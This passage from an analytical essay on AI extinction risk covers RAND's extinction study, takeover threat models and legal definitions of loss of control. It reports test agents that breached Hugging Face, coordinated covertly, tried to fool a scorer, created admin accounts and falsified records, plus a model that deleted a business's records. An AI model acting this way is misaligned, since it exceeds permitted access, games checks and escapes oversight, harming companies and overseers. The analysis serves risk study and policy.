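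They disagree about culture for similar reasons. The critic expects people with money to pay for culture that is good for them. Kulveit answers that culture determines what people want to pay for. He adds that some of the people whose anonymous accounts influence Elon Musk have less than a ten-millionth of his wealth.

If the critic is right, the likely result is extreme inequality of power, with a few people in charge of obedient AI. The critic can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is only about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If a few people ended up in charge, most others would be disenfranchised, but humans would still direct AI. This counts as "not L" in the formula from the first section, and extinction would be unlikely to follow by Kulveit's route, because the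 people in charge would want to live.

The critic also thinks that a slow process gives people time to respond. They could wait until they understood the problem better, then use AI to help solve it. If AI is only slightly misaligned, millions of AI systems could research how to reduce the misalignment during the years when people are supposedly losing influence. If those systems sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power.

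This assumes that people could act together once they saw the problem. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong post, was unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race that human diplomats could not, but AI diplomats might also race to commit their governments to threats, or advise them to reject any deal that could cost them power later.

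## RAND's study of how AI could cause extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed. Other arguments about extinction mostly concern what an AI would want, or what an automated economy would leave for people to live on. If an AI could not kill everyone, people might permanently lose control of AI and some of them would still survive.

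Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill every human. Scenarios that ended only in the collapse of civilisation did not count.

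The team did not estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that such predictions help anyone make policy or reduce the risk.

One convincing scenario would have refuted their hypothesis. Three unconvincing ones could not have proved it, because an AI might use some fourth method.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and the atmosphere

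The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could include AI in its launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make them, or AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

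RAND found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 of 8.2 billion people alive, a disease would have to kill all but about one in two million. Some communities would also isolate themselves once they heard about the outbreak, so the AI would have to reach them separately.

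Vermeer's article and the report differ slightly on pandemics. In Scientific American, he calls them a plausible extinction threat. In the report passage that The Sociable quotes, the team writes that it could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

The third route is deliberate change to the atmosphere. The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and someone who secretly made and released enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and accepted that it might refute their hypothesis. It is their clearest extinction scenario but also the one least related to AI, because they found it unclear what AI would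 contribute.

A project on that scale would take a long time, which people could use to respond. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news outlet summarising an analysis in the journal Nature, an AI would need considerable ability to act in the physical world, and people might detect and stop it before the damage became irreversible. This offers some protection if governments can still inspect and close factories when the AI starts making the gases, but much less if they have already lost that power.

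The team concluded that extinction was not plausible by any of the three routes unless someone intended it, and that even then there would be major obstacles. They also considered an AI combining several methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. And they warned that a collapse could leave the survivors so vulnerable that the next natural catastrophe would kill them all. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, points out that some cataclysms in Earth's past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

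The warning about survivors weakens the team's conclusion about intent. Suppose a faulty AI starts a nuclear war, a million people survive, and a volcanic eruption kills all their descendants 200 years later. Humans would have died out partly because of AI, although nobody intended it.

### What an AI would need

Vermeer's team identified four things that an AI would need to cause extinction, and concluded that without all four it would fail:

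1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The fourth is easy to overlook. AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, spare parts and technicians. If a pandemic killed most of the technicians, the AI would probably stop working while some people were still alive. To kill the survivors too, an AI would need robots that could do almost any physical task, or some other substitute for human workers.

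An AI might escape human control without meeting all these conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could cause humanity to lose control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Deception and access are on both lists. But an AI could take power without wanting everyone dead. It could also take power while it still relied on human technicians, and it would then have to keep at least some people alive.

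The first condition is more controversial, because Yudkowsky, Soares and Greenblatt all think AI could kill everyone while pursuing some other aim. RAND's team studied deliberate attacks, so we can't learn much about this possibility from their findings.

RAND's researchers reasoned that nobody could ruin the atmosphere unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. That is reasonable while people can object. But if AI systems ran the world's industry and nobody could stop them, they could heat the planet openly without wanting to harm people, just as people build a road through a forest without wanting to harm the beetles. RAND's first condition may therefore apply only while humans are still in control.

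Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He points out that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

### From an AI failure to no survivors

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) argues that extinction needs a separate analysis because warnings about it often go from a believable AI failure to everyone's death with little explanation of what happens in between. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. So anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the disaster or survive it.

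The Sienickis set out a typical path to extinction as a chain:

1. Someone misuses an AI system, or the system behaves dangerously.
2. This has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what people need also fail.
7. Humanity dies out, or suffers some other permanent loss.

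For example, an AI system that manages a power grid might cut off a city's electricity. The blackout could spread to neighbouring countries, and engineers might be unable to restart the grid, causing hospitals and food supplies to fail across a continent. Each stage would need its own evidence, and even in the worst case, people on other continents would survive.

RAND's three routes to extinction could fail at different steps in this chain. Nuclear weapons could be catastrophic for civilisation, but the team expects survivors, so that route fails near the end. For pathogens, the main doubt is whether isolated communities would survive. The atmospheric route could cause extinction if nobody interrupted it, so the best chance of survival is at the fourth step.

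The Sienickis do not estimate a probability, but a simple calculation shows what such an estimate would depend on. There are six transitions between the seven stages. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting from the first failure to extinction would be

0.5⁶ = 0.016, or about 1.6%.

A long chain can make extinction look very unlikely even if no single step does. But the steps may share a cause. The Sienickis point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may help people both prevent a disaster and recover from it. If the first transition still had a 50% chance, but the weakness behind it made each of the other five 90% likely, the result would be

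0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.30, or about 30%.

Permanent loss of control could be a shared cause of this kind. A government that could no longer direct the AI systems running its ports, laboratories and power stations would find it harder to intervene in a disaster and to feed the survivors. Loss of control would then make several steps towards extinction more likely at once, even if it had not caused the original disaster.

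The chain does not fit gradual disempowerment, which the Sienickis treat as a separate path, because disempowerment can happen without a disaster that people would have to survive. Evidence that people are delegating too much to AI may be a good reason to worry about disempowerment, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will die.

### Extinction while people control AI

Humans could also die out while AI does exactly what its users want, as in the earlier example of a group that orders an AI to design a pathogen. The Sienickis include such cases and add that people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy.

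RAND's findings apply to these cases too, because the "actor" who intends extinction could be a person. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) quotes a passage in which the RAND team found it plausible that various human actors could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. Vermeer also says that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves.

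RAND treats loss of control as a separate subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published two months after the extinction study, defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition excludes a weapon that people deliberately built using AI that followed their instructions, regardless of how many people the weapon killed.

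People who wanted to misuse AI could supply much of what it lacked. They would already have the aim, and they could act in the physical world and keep the AI running. They might need the AI only for knowledge or planning beyond them.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI, made a related argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement about extinction. They complained that the phrase "risks from AI" suggests an autonomous agent that has gone rogue. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help. In their view, the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who controlled it and used it to gain power and wealth. They counted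 the AI executives who had signed the statement among these people, and worried that regulations against future rogue AI would strengthen those executives' position.

They are probably right about the order for most kinds of harm, since a person can use AI that is too weak to carry out a plan by itself. AI has also become more useful to people who build weapons. According to Mediafax, Anthropic said in 2026 that its models could do some tasks in conventional weapons development at a level that used to require human specialists.

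The argument is less convincing for extinction. Someone who wants power or wealth needs other people to rule or to trade with, so the motives that Lazar and colleagues find in the history of technology are reasons not to kill everyone. A rogue human who wanted extinction would have to want their own death too, or expect to be the last to die. If the attackers died in their own pandemic, they would need to have left machines that could look for survivors without them. That would take much more capable AI than starting an outbreak would.

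Misuse could also kill people sooner than an AI takeover without being the larger danger. Christiano's 2023 figures, for example, imply that the death of most humans is over four times as likely if there is an AI takeover as if there isn't. Someone could accept those figures and still think deaths from misuse would happen first.

The two dangers call for partly different work. An off switch does not help if the attacker controls it, and an AI that reliably does what its user wants would be useful to an attacker. It would help more if the AI refused or the attacker could not get access to it. In Scientific American, Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on gases that heat the planet and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make extinction harder to cause, whether a person or an AI attempted it.

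### Known weapons and unknown ones

The Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study. People who fear superintelligence often expect it to invent weapons that nobody has thought of. A medieval engineer who listed every known way to take a castle could have wrongly concluded that the walls would always hold, because he would not have thought of aircraft.

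Vermeer argues that some of these predictions rest on so many assumptions nobody can check that the debate risks being about faith instead of evidence, according to Mediafax, citing Nature. A reader of the Observatory's post similarly complained that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and thought the post should have begun by describing a strategy that RAND had missed.

If nobody can describe a weapon, nobody can show that it would work, so Vermeer has good reason not to count it as evidence. But the engineer's list was incomplete even though nobody could have told him what was missing. RAND's positive findings are therefore more secure than its negative one. The two routes that the team could not exclude remain possible whatever a superintelligence invents, whereas the finding that nuclear weapons would leave survivors applies only to nuclear weapons.

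They also draw different practical conclusions from the uncertainty. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. The Observatory calls this an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. Stix and colleagues at Apollo had used the same kind of uncertainty to argue that society should assume it is unsafe. RAND's findings don't settle this disagreement, which depends on how much risk people should accept for the benefits.

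The Observatory has a better argument that doesn't depend on unknown weapons. People seldom seize power by killing all their subjects. When the German air force bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by showing that resistance was hopeless. It might also prevent most resistance by manipulating what people believe or hiring them with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

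The Dutch example is slightly weaker than it looks, since the Netherlands was free again five years later because other countries went on fighting. An AI would have to defeat or deceive every country that could threaten it, and keep them all from recovering. It would still not have to kill everyone. A nuclear war that left hundreds of millions of survivors would not meet RAND's test for extinction, but it might be more than enough to end organised resistance.

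RAND's team studied an AI that has to hide from people who can still stop it, so their findings are a poor guide to the probability of extinction once people have permanently lost control. At that point, the AI would have no need to hide, and it could spend centuries building machines to replace its human technicians. It would still need a reason to kill everyone, or at least to continue doing something that killed them, and RAND's team deliberately left open whether an AI would have one.

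## Whether the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are an early stage of extinction risk

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing these agents, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. Two months later, people inside the industry warned that AI might soon take over the internet, or kill everyone within a decade, and newspapers reported the breach and the warnings together. The breach was clearly a failure of control, but it is less clear whether it was an early stage of something that could cause extinction.

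### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them from doing harm. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

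Some of the tasks were probably impossible because of mistakes in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI let three outside investigators study what had happened. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, who had estimated the year before how many people would die if AI took over. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside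 their task, but joined anyway, partly to help the group.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had found the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes a simpler motive, stealing the solutions. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents already had the answers, although its team had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable.

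Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

At first, people did little to end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, when agents gained control of part of its own research systems, and linked it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and shut down the research model by the end of the month.

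Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, staff responding to an alert found that agents taking the same test were communicating with one another, but advised there was no need to stop it.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September in which models under test got into real organisations' systems, and one model deleted a business's records, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In May a Google Gemini model under test entered three companies' systems, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*.

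### How the September warnings connected control to death

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He warned mainly about death, but he also expected superhuman systems to "acquire real power and resources", which is about control.

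Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate is specifically of extinction, and the missing plan is for systems far more capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

If AI could cause extinction only through a takeover, Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of extinction within the decade is compatible with very different estimates of how likely a takeover is. If Greenblatt is right that about 25% of takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of a takeover would have to be at least 40%. If a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a chance of little more than 10% would be enough.

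In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the ones in July. He wrote that a swarm able to take over the whole internet through a "persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked computers) might be only six to twelve months away. According to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning is about loss of control and financial damage, which at that size would fall in the middle degree of Apollo's scale, well short of extinction.

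Amodei's warning therefore builds directly on the breach but does not mention extinction, while Hubinger's is about extinction but depends on AI becoming much more capable. Newspapers connected the incidents to extinction; the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported Hubinger's estimate, gave the 700 agents as an example of what pessimists had long feared, and added that a future AI might see wiping out humans as a means to an end.

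Yoshua Bengio made a similar connection more cautiously in an interview with AFP, reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He said that AI might one day no longer need people to do things in the physical world, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He added that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. For Bengio, extinction is one end of a range of outcomes and would become possible only after AI had changed a great deal.

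### The argument that the incidents are an early stage

A small loss of control could be a precursor of a catastrophe in two ways. It could help cause a larger loss of control, as a crack in an aircraft's wing may grow until the wing breaks. It could also reveal a fault that more capable systems will share, just as the crack is a reason to inspect every other plane of the same design.

There is some evidence that earlier failures helped cause later ones. OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another in May, during training. The research model behind most of the July attack was in training then, and agents based on it soon found a new way to communicate. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that one kind of out-of-bounds behaviour became more common as training went on. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained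 administrator access to an OpenAI system by building on what earlier agents had left behind.

The more common argument is that the breach revealed a fault that will become more dangerous as AI improves. Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July.

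The panel also explains why more capable AI would not fix the problem. Mistakes in sums usually become rarer as a system gets better at arithmetic, but a system that is trying to cheat will get better at cheating as its abilities improve. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's warning that improvements in planning and problem-solving can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

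The same failure could happen on a larger scale. More capable agents might hide from a company's staff as well as from an automated scorer. They could keep running secretly on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and influence the training of the next model. If the company had by then handed most of its research to AI, the agents might control the company without anyone noticing, and governments that depended on its models would be exposed too. The agents might then be able to seize power. Whether humans went extinct would depend on the answers to questions about motives and resources that Soares and Christiano disagree about.

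At an event during the General Assembly, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, both AI safety organisations, said that a major catastrophe was avoided in July either by chance or because the models were pursuing very specific objectives, according to El Cronista's *UN*. If narrow objectives kept the damage small, the agents would have needed a more ambitious goal as well as greater capability to cause a catastrophe.

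Supporters of the early-stage view can reply that ambitious goals may arise from ordinary tasks. The July agents adopted the goal of getting into another company's servers as a way to pass a test, without anyone giving them that goal. An agent with a task that takes years, such as making a company as profitable as possible, might similarly try to gain money, computing power and influence, and to prevent people from interfering, because these would help it succeed. This is plausible, but the breach is evidence only that agents can adopt much less ambitious goals in this way.

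### The argument that they are not

Sceptics can point out that people contained the breach, that the agents were only trying to do well on a test, and that they did not try to gain lasting power.

Calling the incidents "contained" overstates how much control people had. Many of the runs stopped without anyone deciding to stop them, and OpenAI discovered its part in the attack four days after Hugging Face had made it public. But once OpenAI's staff acted, they shut down the model and rebuilt the affected systems. A takeover would require agents that could survive such a response.

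The agents do not seem to have meant any harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is not very reassuring by itself, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to kill people out of indifference rather than malice. The agents' modest goal is more reassuring, because fooling a scorer does not require permanent power over the world.

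Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test, to get information for the others, and several ended their own runs by doing so. An AI that cared above all about its own survival would be unlikely to do this. But a group of AIs willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could be harder to stop.

The agents created administrator accounts, which could have given them lasting access. They also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. But in the cases METR saw, these were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

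RAND's four requirements for an AI to cause extinction show how far the breach was from that outcome.

| Requirement | In the July breach |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing human extinction | No sign of it |
| Control over key physical systems | None; the agents compromised servers and data |
| The ability to deceive people and avoid detection | Partly; OpenAI failed to recognise the attack for over a week |
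| The ability to keep going without people | None; the agents ran on computers that OpenAI maintained |

This comparison is strong evidence that the agents were not close to being able to kill everyone. It is weaker evidence against the view that the incidents are an early stage of extinction risk, because the early stages of many processes lack most of what the last stage requires. The table would be more informative if later incidents began to fill in what is missing.

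OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In preliminary experiments, it found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they had the instructions and software used in its products. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and it has yet to show that the same instructions would restrain more capable models. But if the result holds up, the breach is a poor guide to what agents will do in ordinary use.

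Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, whereas METR's evidence suggests the agents were trying too hard to pass, but agents can be difficult to control even if they don't resent people.

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. That is a reason to worry about misuse, but it is not evidence about whether agents will become harder to control.

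In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez suggest a middle position. They compare AI to tame goats that escaped on islands and destroyed the vegetation, and to printing, which spread religious revolt that its early users could neither predict nor contain, until states learned to use printing for their own purposes. They think people may be able to change course if they recognise the problem early, but that clumsy attempts at control can make it worse. The printing example shows that losing control of a technology can be temporary. It is less useful for judging AI agents because they, unlike printing presses, can look for ways around the people who own them.

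### How much the breach should change an estimate

Much of this disagreement is about how surprising the breach would have been if AI were not heading towards a takeover. Suppose someone thought in June that there was a 20% chance that current training methods would eventually produce agents that seek lasting power. If she thinks the breach was three times as likely in that case as otherwise, she should now put the chance at

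(0.20 × 3) ÷ (0.20 × 3 + 0.80) = 0.43, or 43%.

But she might think that almost any persistent agent would cheat if it had an impossible task and could talk to others. The breach might then be only 1.2 times as likely, and the chance should rise only to 23%.

Even a large change of this kind would mostly affect the probability that people lose control, not the probability that they die if they do. In the first section's illustration, where the conditional probability of extinction is 30%, raising the chance of permanently losing control from 10% to 20% would increase the total chance of extinction from 3.9% to 6.8%. If the conditional probability were only 5%, the same change would increase the total from 1.4% to 1.8%. Two people could therefore learn the same thing about control from the breach, but only the one with the higher conditional probability would have much reason to become more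 worried about extinction.

### The February judgement and what has changed since

Bengio and over 100 other experts published the International AI Safety Report (2026) on 3 February, five months before the breach. They judged that AI systems were beginning to show some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were not yet capable enough to cause one. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, they called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

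The breach does not contradict that judgement. The experts count an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI regained it within weeks. But the agents' ability to work together and go unnoticed makes the judgement look less secure than it did in February.

The UN panel's brief of 21 September comes closest to a revision. It defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July breach arguably meets this definition, because OpenAI could not direct or stop an attack it had not noticed. So the two documents can reach different conclusions about the same event without disagreeing about what AI can do.

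The panel says the immediate lesson of the breach is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI described only control of systems in its research environment, and said that customer data and products were unaffected. The events count as loss of control under the UN panel's definition, but probably not under the Safety Report's. The next danger Russell mentioned was to financial markets, not to human survival.

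### What later evidence would support either view

Amodei's warning can be checked between March and September 2027, six to twelve months after his essay. If agents had taken over much of the internet by then and people could not remove them, the early-stage view would look much stronger. If they had not, that would be weaker evidence against that view, because he said only that a swarm could be capable of this.

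The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to whether they are an early stage of extinction risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% more than the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise came just after the Hugging Face breach had made people more likely to notice and report incidents. The count is also a poor measure of their severity.

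Knowing what the agents were trying to do would be more informative. The early-stage view would gain support if agents tried to keep running after their tasks had ended, collected money or computing power that no task required, or deceived the people investigating them. The support would be stronger if this happened in ordinary products with safeguards switched on.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to classify. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause may be training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, dangerous behaviour can arise without the unusual combination of causes that OpenAI blamed for the July breach. But the agent did no harm, and there is no sign that it was seeking power.

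People can also blame AI for things it did not do. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed instead to insufficient network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

The best evidence against the early-stage view would come from safely recreating the conditions of the July test with more capable models. If those models also faced impossible tasks and could communicate, but cheated less and stopped when someone told them to, it would be hard to argue that greater capability makes this failure worse. Researchers could also test whether agents would do more serious harm in other circumstances, which METR's investigation did not cover.

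Evidence about extinction would have to be of a different kind. If robots could maintain power stations and data centres without human technicians, AI would have one less practical reason to keep people alive. Another test would be whether agents stopped when people's lives stood in the way of an unrelated goal. Stopping would support Christiano's view that AI might care about people at least slightly, while carrying on would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The agents in July carried on after recognising that the attack was unethical, but they were breaking into a company's servers, which does not show what they would do if lives were at stake.

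## How laws define loss of control

The July breach of Hugging Face was arguably a loss of control by the UN panel's definition but not by the Safety Report's. Researchers can leave this question open, but a company that must report a loss of control within days needs to know whether one has happened. In 2025, officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington each wrote a text that mentions loss of control, but the texts differ on what counts as one.

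The European text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July. The Code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show this in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

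On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists as part of the state's statutes. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The federal bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

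### What counts as a loss of control

The Code defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns people's control over the model and does not require the model to do harm. If a model only summarises documents but its stop command fails one time in ten, its developer cannot reliably shut it down, so the model arguably fits the definition.

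SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" but does not define it. The closest passage, on catastrophic risk, covers a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide, treats this as loss of control. But "evading" suggests that the model acts to escape. If a company delegated so much to a model that nobody could supervise it any more, that would be passive loss of control in the Safety Report's terms, and a court might have to decide whether SB 53 covered it.

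The Senate bill has the longest definition, listing seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". Some are serious, such as subverting shutdown mechanisms or pursuing goals that the designers did not intend. But an AI system also qualifies if it "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". The Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy arguably did that, as did the coding system that deleted a database despite instructions to change nothing. Apollo's researchers classed the database deletion as only a Deviation.

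None of the three requires a loss of control to be irreversible. In the Code, irreversibility is one of several features that can contribute to a risk being "systemic", but it is not essential, and Stix and colleagues also conclude that the Code's definition does not necessarily imply it. The Code probably differs from the Safety Report because the two documents have different purposes, not because rival experts disagreed. Yoshua Bengio led the report and was also one of the chairs who drafted the Code's chapter. The report describes an outcome for researchers and governments to study. Developers use the Code to decide what to check before they sell a model, and it would be too late to check once a loss of control was irreversible.

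SB 53 is the only one of the three with numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes even one death or bodily injury.

Gradual disempowerment falls largely outside these definitions. No single incident causes it, so it does not meet California's test for catastrophic risk. People might still be able to shut down each model, as the Code requires, long after they had come to depend on all of them together. The Senate bill comes closest to covering it, since its "adverse AI incidents" include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. But the bill lists this separately from loss of control.

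| | European Commission's Code | California Legislature's SB 53 | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | None, but catastrophic risk includes a model evading control | Any of seven behaviours, from breaking a rule to subverting shutdown |
| Harm threshold | None | One death or injury for a report; more than 50 people or $1 billion for a catastrophic risk | None for six of the behaviours; the seventh must be "harmful to humanity" |
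| Must be irreversible | No | No | No |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce the risk before sale; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Join a federal testing programme before deployment |
| Extinction | Not among the listed risks | Not mentioned | Not by name, but the bill refers to "existential threats to humanity" |
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Law | Proposal, in committee in June 2026 |

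### What developers have to do

Both American texts apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10²⁵. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

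CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers following the Code must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before selling a model, a developer must work out how each risk could arise, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

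The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A developer has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The five-day deadline covers "self-exfiltration", a type of breach in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage.

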